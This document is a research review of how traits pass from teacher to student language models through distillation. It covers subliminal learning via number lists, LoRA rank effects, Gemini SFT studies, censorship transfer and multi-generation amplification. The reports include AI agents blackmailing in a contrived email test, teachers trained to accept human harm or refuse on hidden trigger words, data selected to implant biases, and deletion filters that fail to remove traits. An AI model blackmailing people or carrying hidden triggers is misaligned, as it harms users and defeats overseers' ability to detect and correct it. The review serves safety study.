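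A written number records only one draw from the teacher's probabilities. On average, training on such draws pushes the student in the same direction as training on the full probabilities, but with much more noise. *Beyond Owls* compares the two methods using a teacher trained to predict the outputs of a small neural network. The teacher's predictions had an R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on unrelated word lists reached 0.38, while one trained only on the words scored 0.00. A developer has its own models' probabilities, so it could pass on more to a successor than someone who has only the text.

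### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

The rank of a LoRA add-on is the number of independent directions in which it can change each table of weights. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate values. These are the shares of answers from Qwen2.5-7B students that named the teacher's animal:

| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
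|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

Which preference passes on better depends on the LoRA rank. At rank 8, a love of cats passes on better than a love of eagles. At rank 128 the order is reversed, and the cat-loving teacher's students name the cat less often than the original model does. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

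They also found that the effect depends heavily on the system prompt. Students of the wolf-preferring teacher were trained with Qwen's default prompt, which identifies the model as Qwen. At rank 32, they named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 12.9% when tested with an empty one. In another experiment, the prompt identified the model as Claude during both training and testing. At rank 8, this raised the wolf's share of answers from 20.8% to 65.6% and cut the cat's from 39.0% to 0.7%.

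Blank and colleagues also found no transfer from number lists under full fine-tuning in any of three models. They still think the mechanism is real and that this result shows one of its limits, because full fine-tuning copies the steering vector more weakly. When they gave teachers strong steering vectors for traits such as talking like a pirate, full fine-tuning passed the traits on, though less strongly than LoRA did.

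Hu and colleagues provide further evidence that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA. They trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and this produced subliminal learning even in models that had shown none with the usual LoRA setup. The effect also appeared in the digit network without LoRA.

The two groups' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Nief and colleagues report that at ranks below 64, the single strongest direction in the add-on is enough to reproduce most of the effect, which fits well with Blank and colleagues' single vector. The mechanism also works outside LoRA, so "artifact" is too strong a word, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect is fragile. A developer can't estimate how much of a trait will pass on without knowing the rank, the prompt and other training settings that have nothing to do with the trait.

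The two groups' results differ even for the same animal. At rank 8, Qwen students named the cat in 39.0% of answers in Nief and colleagues' experiment and 67.7% in Blank and colleagues' standard setup. The groups used different learning rates, numbers of passes and scaling for the add-on. Their results also differ on whether the trait transfers when the optimizer, the rule that turns each training signal into a change in the weights, is plain stochastic gradient descent, which applies the same learning rate to every weight. Nief and colleagues found transfer, but Blank and colleagues did not, even with the same settings.

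OpenAI could settle part of the dispute by revealing how its fine-tuning service trains a model, which it does not disclose. The strongest and most consistent results came from GPT models that Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned through that service. If the service uses LoRA, these results fit both accounts, but if it updates all the weights, they are a strong counterexample to the claim that full fine-tuning prevents transfer. Without that information, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the results would also apply to the way a developer trains its own releases.

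### When ordinary text carries the trait

A student model can also pick up a trait from text that no biased teacher wrote. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started with an existing dataset of preferred and rejected responses. According to Hu and colleagues, the method scores each example by how well it agrees with a model whose system prompt induces the trait, then keeps the highest-scoring examples. A student trained on this subset acquires a bias that was not originally in the data.

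Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by log-linearity. For a system prompt s, a question x and a response y, the idea is roughly:

log p(y | s, x) ≈ u(s) · v(x, y)

The vector u depends only on the system prompt, and v only on the question and the response. A prompt such as "You love cats" changes u, which makes some responses slightly more likely, including responses that never mention cats. Each selected example favors such a response, and the effects of thousands of examples add up to shift the student in the same direction as the prompt would have.

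Aden-Ali and colleagues also report that the selected text affects models with different architectures. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives conditions under which transfer must go in the right direction but doesn't rule out transfer when those conditions aren't met. Blank and colleagues' account suggests why ordinary language might transfer traits to a wider range of models than numbers do. Some effects of a steering vector, such as a warmer tone, would be the same for any model, while others depend on one model's weights. Filtered number lists keep only the model-specific effects, while ordinary language can keep both kinds.

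### Which successors meet the conditions

Hidden transfer matters most when a developer trains an earlier checkpoint on outputs from a later version of the same model. The two share their starting weights, as the theorem requires. Even then, the trait may not appear if the later version has moved far from those weights or if the developer uses full fine-tuning.

Sibling models, which developers fine-tune separately from the same pretrained model, also largely meet the conditions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are probably siblings, and traits did pass between them. Blank and colleagues studied two siblings, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, and found that each one's steering vector helped predict what the other wrote under the same trait prompt, though less for numbers than for ordinary language. This suggests that the siblings represent traits similarly, but Blank and colleagues did not test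 whether one could pass a trait to the other.

The closest evidence on newly pretrained models, which probably do not meet the conditions, comes from Blank and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on numbers generated by a Qwen2.5-7B that favored cats. The 7B student named the cat 66 percentage points more often than the original model did, while changes in the other four ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 points. They also found no clear transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. Because these models differ in size or architecture as well as in starting weights, the results can't show what would happen if a developer pretrained the same architecture again from a new random start. The theorem would give no guarantee in that case.

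## What students inherit from a teacher's ordinary outputs

Developers usually train a successor on an earlier model's answers to the kinds of requests users make, such as questions, coding tasks and role-play, rather than on number lists. In some experiments, students acquired traits from such answers even when their starting weights differed from the teacher's. In others, a strong and obvious trait did not transfer at all.

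### Three habits of Gemini

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published an informal study of three traits in the company's Gemini models. The first is negative emotion. Gemini expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the intensity from 0 to 10. The second is a tendency to doubt the current date. The team gave Gemini 800 prompts to summarize documents dated 2026 and counted how often it doubted that the year was 2026. The third is blackmail. In the team's contrived test, an AI agent reading a company's email finds evidence of an affair that it could use as leverage.

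The team already suspected supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, the team had applied only Gemini's SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored similarly to the released versions on a range of safety tests, although the team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

A trait that appears after SFT could come from the pretrained model, the prompts or the answers. To separate these, the team borrowed prompts from Olmo 3, an openly documented model that shows none of the three traits to the same degree:

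1. The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and kept them fixed.
2. It collected four sets of answers to them. One was the original Olmo data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 wrote the other three.
3. It trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set.
4. It tested the students for the three traits and compared them with one another and with their teachers.

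All four students had the same starting weights and prompts, so differences between them must come from the answers or from chance variation between training runs.

Doubt about the date and blackmail persisted when the student trained on answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it trained on the original Olmo answers. Students of Kimi and GLM also tended to score higher on the traits where their teachers did. But negative emotion fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference. The team suspects that something in Gemini's own SFT prompts, or in the answers to them, produces the negative emotion, but did not investigate further.

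The students scored consistently below their teachers on date doubt and above them on blackmail. If the student trained on Olmo's answers serves as the control, and an untreated teacher would have blackmailed about as rarely as that student, the retention ratio for blackmail is above 1. But a released model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro has no untreated version, so the denominator of its ratio always depends on an assumption about how such a version would behave.

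### Explanations that survive

Subliminal learning usually requires a shared starting model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights, so the team counts its result as evidence against subliminal learning. The students of Kimi and GLM add to this evidence, because other developers pretrained those teachers. Subtle signals could still have contributed, since the text that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected also affected models with different architectures. The result is therefore evidence only against signals that work solely between models with matching weights.

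Changing the answers while keeping the prompts fixed removed date doubt and blackmail, so pretraining had not locked these traits in and the prompts alone had not produced them. It is also unlikely that the student just learned from the data that it was Gemini and then copied Gemini's behavior from its pretraining text, because all three traits should then have moved together.

Two explanations remain. The first is ordinary generalization, in which some answers show the trait too mildly for a filter to catch and the student extends it to stronger forms. The second is that training pushes the student toward the persona of an assistant that would have written all these answers, and that assistant also doubts dates or blackmails people, even if no single answer shows either behavior.

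The team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random in different proportions. Doubt about the date rose smoothly with Gemini's share, while much of the blackmail appeared at a smaller share. Both traits therefore seem to come from something spread across many answers. This fits the persona explanation slightly better, but mild examples spread through the data would produce a similar pattern.

### Why deleting the examples fails

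A natural way to remove an unwanted trait is to delete the training examples that seem to cause it. The team tested this on two small groups of the 10,000 prompts: 734 where an answer mentioned a date and 540 where an answer involved role-play. When Gemini answered the date prompts and Olmo answered the rest, the student doubted the date. When Olmo answered the date prompts and Gemini answered the rest, the doubt disappeared. The student's tendency to blackmail depended on the role-play prompts in the same way.

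Deleting the date prompts had almost no effect; a student trained on Gemini's remaining answers still doubted the date. The team thinks that a student with no examples of how to answer these prompts generalizes from related behavior in the remaining data, while a replacement answer teaches it a different response.

A successful replacement therefore does not show that the original answers caused the trait, since the new answers may have suppressed a habit the student would have learned from other data. The reverse test is better evidence of a cause, because adding Gemini's answers to a few prompts was enough to produce the trait. Blackmail seems to have many such causes. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which Gemini or Olmo had refused, also increased blackmail.

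Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried deletion on a wider set of habits, such as bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned a 7B Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples, ranked the examples by their likely influence on each habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. They tried several ranking methods, including a judge model and measures based on the model's activations and gradients. Except for refusal, deleting the highest-ranked examples rarely reduced a habit more than deleting the same number at random.

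The ranking methods worked when the cause was concentrated in one part of the training data. In a separate test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the trained model gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%. Deleting the 6,000 that a judge model ranked highest, of which 5,837 were financial advice, reduced it to zero.

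Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits were already in Olmo before SFT, and that almost any assistant-style data brings them out. Training only on coding problems did produce all the habits except refusal, though some were weaker. But their inexpensive student gave usable answers in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% for the released Olmo model, so filtering might work differently in a full training run.

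If they are right, some of the similarity between a teacher and its student comes from similar pretraining documents rather than from copying. Comparing that student with one trained on a different teacher's outputs for the same prompts would reveal this, and the DeepMind team made that comparison.

### The same tests on open models

An independent researcher repeated much of the Gemini study with open-weights models. The teachers answered 20,000 prompts of the kind used for Olmo, and the researcher used LoRA to train students from other model families on the answers.

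In the experiment on negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was a pretrained 9B Qwen3.5 model. The researcher first deleted every answer in which a judge found any distress, 1,011 of the 20,000, but the student's distress still averaged 0.68 out of 10. A stricter filter removed 1,988 answers and left the average at 0.63, still higher than for a student whose teacher was a Llama model. Most of the distress was mild. Deleting every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma but did not change its distress, which is further evidence against the idea that it was acting out a remembered identity.

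So negative emotion did depend on the teacher here, unlike in the Gemini study. The two studies used similar prompts but different teachers and students. Gemma 3 is among the most distressed models tested this way, and a less extreme teacher may have too little of the trait to pass on.

The researcher also studied blackmail, with Gemma 4 31B as the teacher, and Chinese censorship, with Qwen3.5 9B as the teacher. They measured censorship by how often a model denied documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs.

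| | Blackmail | Denial of documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | about 100% | about 44% |
| Student before training | 4.7% | about 1% |
| Student after training | 25.8% | over 30% |
| After deleting related prompts | 26.2% | about 35% |
| After supplying another model's answers to related prompts | 8.7% | about 5% |

With the untrained student as the baseline, the retention ratio is about 0.22 for blackmail and 0.79 for censorship after filtering. Both figures are rough. The censorship student was a pretrained 3B Llama model that had never learned to answer questions, so some of its false denials may come from learning to answer at all rather than from the teacher's censorship.

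How much blackmail passed on depended on the student as well as the teacher. The blackmail in the table passed to Nemotron 3 Super, a 120B model that had already had chat training. The pretrained 9B Qwen model, trained on the same teacher's answers, blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. The 3B Llama model reached 3%, but it could hardly follow the scenario. The same teacher therefore gives a ratio of about 0.2 or about 0, depending on the student.

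Deleting and replacing examples had much the same effects as they had for Gemini. For blackmail, deleting the 844 related role-play prompts changed nothing, but replacing their answers with a clean model's removed most of the increase in blackmail. The censorship filter found only four China-related examples among the 20,000, so the researcher added 660 new questions about China instead of deleting examples. The student's denials rose to 48% with Qwen's answers to these questions and fell to about 5% with a more honest model's answers.

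There is no such replication for the tendency to doubt the date. The researcher could not detect it in any candidate teacher, but the test may have been too weak, since it also missed the tendency in three Gemini models. A reader of the Google DeepMind study ran a quick check and found that Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

### Censorship that did not pass on

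CTGT, a company that sells AI models, reported the opposite result for censorship in July 2026. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens many political subjects. The student improved at finance but did not become more censored.

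Their test pairs each China-related question with a similar one about another country. A question about the Great Leap Forward famine, for example, is paired with one about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Judge models from four American developers rate each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Comparing the scores within a pair shows whether a model avoids painful subjects in general or only when they concern China.

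On 76 pairs about politics, the answers of the teacher, DeepSeek, were on average 45.5 points more censored for China. The gap was 0.4 points for the untouched GPT-OSS-120B, −1.4 for DeepSeek's student, and 0.3 for a control student trained on its own corrected reasoning. Assuming that an uncensored DeepSeek would have no gap, the retention ratio is about −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. Another 76 pairs concerned economic events with political weight, such as the freezing of deposits at rural banks in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, Yu and colleagues still found no significant difference between the student and the untouched model.

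CTGT has a commercial interest in this result, and its report also advertises the cost and accuracy of its finance model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that the findings help American companies argue for distilling cheaper Chinese models. CTGT has published its questions, scoring instructions and code. But according to its *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, it released the weights of only a 20B finance model and offers the 120B version through a website.

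*InfoOps Bench* (2026) independently confirms part of the claim, that the teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is heavily censored. The model complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about factual claims critical of China. The benchmark did not test CTGT's student.

An older DeepSeek model provides a better check. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek R1 censored and other models did not. They gave these prompts to the six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples from R1, and these students censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the prompts. R1's own rate is 100% because the researchers selected prompts it censored, but R1 also censored more than 90% of new questions in 86 of 96 topic categories. A student that copied R1 on China-related subjects would have censored far more.

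Naseh and colleagues counted an answer as censored if it was a refusal or a stock statement praising China. This count would have missed a student that wrote a full answer denying the facts, and the open-model researcher measured such denials. The two studies may therefore disagree partly because they scored answers differently. CTGT's judges did look for softened and misleading answers, so scoring explains less of its result.

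### Does prompt coverage explain the difference?

One reader of CTGT's announcement thought the result was obvious because the training data came from such a narrow field. If the prompts never raise politics, DeepSeek's answers may contain nothing about how it discusses politics. The Olmo prompts are broad, so a teacher's habits have more chances to appear in its answers.

Naseh and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation. They added censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a 7B Qwen model on the mixture. With 30 such answers, the student censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, a behavior that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples had not produced. Its scores on math and science tests were largely unaffected. With ten censored answers, the student censored 82% of its responses, or 98.5% if all ten gave the same refusal.

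Hidden triggers provide a more controlled test. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain words. The teachers refused 99% or 100% of these requests, but students trained on their sampled answers refused at most 3%, even when the trigger words were common. Students that learned to match the teachers' full probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered requests when trained on everyday instructions, and at most 9% when trained on number prompts. A trait that appears only in certain situations seems to pass on poorly when the training prompts don't bring it out, at least through sampled text.

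Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the open-model student learned to deny facts about China from data with almost no questions about China. It may have learned the habit from other political questions in the data. Early follow-up work suggests this, but nobody has established it.

A harder case for the coverage explanation is Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, who passed on a trait through correct answers to science questions. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm when avoiding it would hurt business goals, and another to avoid the harm. Both teachers answered the same science and math questions, and students from other base models learned from answers that reached the right result. Tang and Yen then measured how often each model avoided harm in new business scenarios:

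| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B teachers | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B students | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B students | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |

The students kept 88% and 75% of the gap between their teachers. This comparison is between two altered teachers, so it requires no assumptions about an untreated one. As with number lists, part of the signal was in the positions where the teachers would have chosen different next tokens, which were about 2% of positions here. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the students fell to 19.6 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Granite. Excluding the same number of random positions did not materially reduce it. The differing tokens were mostly ordinary words, such as "how" and "rather", that no content filter would remove.

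The effect depended on which teacher and student models were paired. When Tang and Yen built the teachers from a Mistral model instead, transfer was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed.

Narrow training data can therefore carry a trait unrelated to its subject. The trait Tang and Yen studied is a general way of weighing harm against other goals, so it may affect word choice in almost any answer. DeepSeek's censorship depends on the topic, so it may leave no trace in a financial calculation. This difference could explain why the two results differ, but the studies also used different teachers, students and training methods. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to both broad and narrow prompts would test the coverage explanation directly, but nobody has done this yet.

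### Refusal after distillation from a reasoning model

Refusal is difficult to trace to a teacher because fine-tuning can weaken it regardless of who wrote the training answers. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families comply with harmful requests more often. These students may have become less likely to refuse without copying anything from their teachers.

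*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) shows how easily inheritance from a teacher could be confused with general damage from fine-tuning. The teacher, a medical model, gave unsafe answers to 33 of 50 harmful prompts. The student gave unsafe answers to 23 before training on the teacher's answers and 43 afterward. With the untrained student as the baseline, the retention ratio would be 2, but there was no control student, so such damage could account for much of the increase.

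A student trained on its teacher's refusals may still refuse less reliably than the teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on refusals by o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, succeeded against o1-mini 3.1% of the time and against its students more often. This may be because the students were trained on the refusals but not the reasoning behind them.

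*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning with ordinary chat models. The students gave stereotyped answers to harmless prompts more often than the chat models (10.5% vs. 4.9%), but leaked private information less often in one test that tried to extract it (49.7% vs. 96.5%). Without the teachers' own scores, these figures can't show how much of the teachers' behavior the students retained.

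Refusal also varies among students of the same teacher. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the 32B Qwen student of R1 was generally the best of the six at refusing risky requests, and the 1.5B student gave the most harmful replies.

Two of R1's students nevertheless share an unusual weakness. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of the 8B Llama student's reasoning determined whether it would refuse. Openings with nearly the same meaning led to consistently different outcomes. The 7B Qwen student, which has a different base model, showed the same pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed gradually during the reasoning. The students may have learned to imitate how R1's deliberation reads without learning the process behind it, but GPT-OSS-20B differs from them in too many other ways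 for this comparison to establish the cause.

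## Experiments that repeat the copying over many generations

Every experiment described so far ends with one student. If that student keeps half of a trait, its own student might keep half of what remains, keep nearly all of it, or show the trait more strongly. Two studies from 2026 followed traits over more generations. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations using number lists, and Roe and colleagues passed seven traits through ordinary text, in some cases for twenty generations. Most of the traits faded or held steady. The main exception was a chain in which each model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer its predecessor's answers.

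### An owl preference over ten generations

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 short exchanges in which every answer named the owl. This copy was the teacher, or generation 0. It continued 30,000 number sequences, and the researchers kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation. They used LoRA to train a fresh copy of the original model on these answers to produce generation 1. Generation 1 then wrote the numbers for generation 2, and so on up to generation 10, with every generation starting from the same original model. The researchers ran three such lineages, each with its own teacher.

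The researchers measured the trait in two ways: the share of answers that named the owl, on 20 questions about choosing an animal, and a probe of the model's activations. For the probe, they took the average shift in each teacher's activations from the original model's after fine-tuning, which gave a direction for each teacher. They then measured how far each student had moved along the combined direction of the other two lineages' teachers. A relative score of 0.6 means the student moved 60% as far along that direction as its own lineage's teacher.

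| | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming the owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| Probe score relative to the teacher | 1 | about 0.75 | about 0.58 |

The original model named the owl in none of 300 answers and the teacher named it in 100% of its answers, so each percentage in the table is also the share of the trait that the generation retained.

Both measures fell most at the first step, the only one where the teacher had learned its preference from sentences about owls. Every later model learned it from numbers, so the later steps give a better idea of how well a model passes on a preference it learned that way.

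At those later steps, the average retention ratio for behavior rose from 0.86 between generations 1 and 5 to 0.93 between generations 5 and 10. The ratio for the probe score rose from 0.955 to 0.985. No constant ratio fits the whole chain. Keeping 55.6% of the trait at every step, as the first step did, would have left only 0.3% at generation 10, while keeping 90%, the average for the later steps, would have left about 35%.

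A power law describes the probe scores more closely:

probe score at generation k ∝ k^(−0.11)

Under this law, the score falls by about 7% each time the generation number doubles, so it falls by the same proportion over the five steps from generation 5 to 10 as in the single step from 1 to 2. Vo and colleagues fitted the curve to the first seven generations and used it to predict the next three. The predictions were 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575, and the measured scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575. This is a good fit, but a smooth curve is easy to extend by three steps, and the law is less certain to hold in a much longer chain.

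Each model's behavioral rate is based on only 60 answers, so the rates are too noisy to establish the shape of the decline. A curve that levels off at 23% fits them slightly better than one that falls to zero, but the rate at generation ten was already below 23%, and the original model never named the owl. Vo and colleagues treat the leveling off as a hypothesis, since a slow enough decline would look the same over ten generations.

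The preference also became narrower. In generation 1, the three students named the owl at least once on 16, 15 and 18 of the 20 questions. By generation 10, this had fallen to 6, 7 and 9. Twelve of 360 answers from generations 5 and 10 expressed a preference for a different animal, compared with none of 960 answers from the original model, the teachers, the first students and the control lineages. These answers resemble the related traits that Zhao and Zhong found after one step, and counting only owl answers would miss them.

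### When the preference disappears from the answers

All training and all the tests in the table used Qwen's default system prompt. When Vo and colleagues tested the generation 10 students with an empty system prompt, none of their 180 answers named the owl. The teachers named the owl in 75% to 87% of answers with the empty prompt, so the test could detect the preference. The students' probe score was still positive on every question, at a little over a quarter of the teachers' level.

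With the empty prompt, students named the owl in only 2 of 180 answers even in generation 1, so the failure to name it did not develop gradually over the chain. The simplest explanation, according to Vo and colleagues, is that students trained under the default prompt learned to express the preference only under that prompt. In Nief and colleagues' work, a student that preferred wolves likewise lost most of that preference when the prompt changed. Schrodi and colleagues found transfer with no system prompt in either training or testing, which suggests that transfer depends on whether the prompt conditions in training and testing match.

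A positive probe score does not prove that a student still has a hidden love of owls, because the students also scored positive on a decoy direction built from two sets of questions about dolphins. A stronger test used the difference between a generation 10 student's activations and the original model's as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original model made it name the owl in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. Vectors from a lineage with no owl training, and from one in which the trait had failed to pass on, produced no owl answers.

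So the student's internal change could still produce the preference under the empty prompt, although the student never expressed it there. But the vector was almost as large as the activations it was added to, so the change may have less effect inside the student than it had in this test.

An auditor who finds a score of zero under one system prompt has weak evidence that a new model has lost the trait. It is also unclear whether a model that never shows a trait can still pass it on. To find out, Vo and colleagues propose continuing a chain after the owl disappears from the answers.

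### Teachers that look the same but pass on different amounts

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers with the same recipe, changing only the random seed. All eight named the owl in every answer, but the share of their number-list answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The number that passed determined the size of the next model's training set.

The teacher with the lowest yield mostly answered in words and produced only 444 usable examples. Its student did not acquire the preference. To test whether the shortage of data could explain this, the researchers trained students on 444 examples from a successful teacher. These students named the owl in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's examples and 2.5% for the original model. These figures come from an older set of questions than the main results. The shortage alone was enough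 to remove nearly all of the effect.

Giving the teacher a larger LoRA add-on made its students name the owl less often. In two variants, the teachers still named the owl every time, but they also wrote about owls in 72% to 83% of their answers to the number task. The filter discarded those answers, and the first-generation students named the owl in 1.7% and 0% of their answers. Having less data was only part of the reason. With 4,467 examples from the original teacher, students named the owl in 15.0% of answers, compared with 1.7% for a student trained on the same number of examples from one of the variants.

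These differences matter for the retention ratios because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages for high yields. The ratios describe chains that had already passed the first step, and a randomly chosen teacher might pass on nothing. A developer could compensate for a low yield by generating more data. The results also cover only one harmless trait, one model and one LoRA setup.

### Seven traits passed on through ordinary text

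Roe and colleagues used training data that could show the trait openly. They studied seven traits: bliss (a mystical, effusive tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, misalignment (giving harmful advice) and pessimism about NVIDIA's stock. They trained a seed model on a small set of examples to give it one of these traits. That model wrote training data for the next model, and the process repeated. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had up to 70 billion parameters.

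The experiments used three training methods. In SFT, each model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and the next model trained on the answers. In synthetic document fine-tuning, each model wrote a free-form document from an opening such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model trained on the documents. This method imitates, on a tiny scale, how machine-written text enters pretraining data. In DPO, each model learned to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's.

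Amplification was defined as a 15-point rise over the seed model at generation four or later. The rule used the highest score from those generations, so a brief spike counted, but a rise that ended by generation three did not. The rule also did not take coherence into account, which turned out to matter.

Under SFT and document training, traits mostly held steady or faded, and the amount of data made a large difference. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 examples, the bliss score stayed roughly constant. When the seed model also trained on enough examples, bliss lasted for at least 20 generations. Roe and colleagues call this "idempotent", meaning that repeating the training has no further effect.

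Chains with only a few dozen examples per generation were erratic. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed model had 24 examples and each later model had 30 or 40, but it fell almost to zero by generation six when the seed model had 26 instead.

Of the 270 document-training chains, 12 amplified their trait: five for bliss, five for pessimism about NVIDIA and two for misalignment. In the NVIDIA chains, the judge model scored general caution rather than pessimism about the company, because the researchers thought an opinion about one company was too narrow to survive many generations. So those five cases are not evidence that a specific belief grew stronger.

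### How often the increases happened again

Roe and colleagues reran selected SFT settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds, to test whether it would recur. They kept the original seed model in half of the reruns and trained a new one in the other half.

| Trait | Amplified again with the same seed model | Amplified again with a new seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarting each generation | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
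| Hopelessness, continuing from the previous weights | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pessimism about NVIDIA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Once a model has acquired a trait, amplification is still rare, but less rare than the result of 1 in 170 implies. The researchers had chosen the smallest numbers of examples that would give the seed model a certain level of the trait. For hopelessness, 14 examples brought the seed model to the 5% threshold and 16 brought it to the 40% one. New seed models trained on so close to the minimum often never acquired the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

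Keeping the seed model gives a fairer test of what happens to a trait already present. Most traits still failed to amplify, but hopelessness amplified in two thirds of the reruns that restarted each generation. That is too often to dismiss as an accident of one run, although the researchers had selected these settings because they had produced amplification before. Amplification under document training also recurred with some other batch sizes and learning rates.

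### Preference optimization without a fresh start

In the main DPO experiment, each generation started from the previous generation's weights. For every prompt, the previous model wrote the preferred answer and the original model wrote the rejected one. Bliss and superstitious optimism increased under a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme level. Misanthropy rose moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

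When Roe and colleagues restarted every generation from the original model, the increase mostly disappeared. It remained only when they used both a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the score stopped rising after the second generation.

The DPO loss helps explain this difference. For one pair of answers, it is:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ) − log( p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ) ] )

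Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, p is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and p_ref is the probability a fixed reference model assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favors y⁺ over y⁻ more strongly than the reference model does, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

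In both designs, the reference is the model from which the generation starts. In a chain that continues from earlier weights, the reference moves with each generation, so nothing holds the model near the original. If each round of training moves a trait 5 points in the same direction from its value at the start of that round, a continuing chain is 40 points from the original after eight rounds, while a chain that restarts from the original each time is only 5 points away.

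Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, but their results suggest that continuing from the same weights is not enough to cause it. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct repeatedly on its own documents without restarting, they found no significant amplification. Under SFT, continuing from the previous weights changed which chains amplified hopelessness but not the overall pattern.

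DPO pushes the trait in the same direction each generation because it rewards the newer model's answers over the older one's. The trait also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back, a setup that still rewards newer answers over older ones. The experiment assumes that users always prefer the latest version, so it can't show how often real users would. Training on the preferences of raters who disliked the trait would push it in the opposite direction.

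### What happens to the writing

Most chains that amplified a trait under SFT and document training also became less coherent. In one SFT chain, the judge scored superstitious optimism near the maximum, although the answers were little more than rows of lucky emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or copied the user's prompt. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because a developer would notice such a model and probably not release it.

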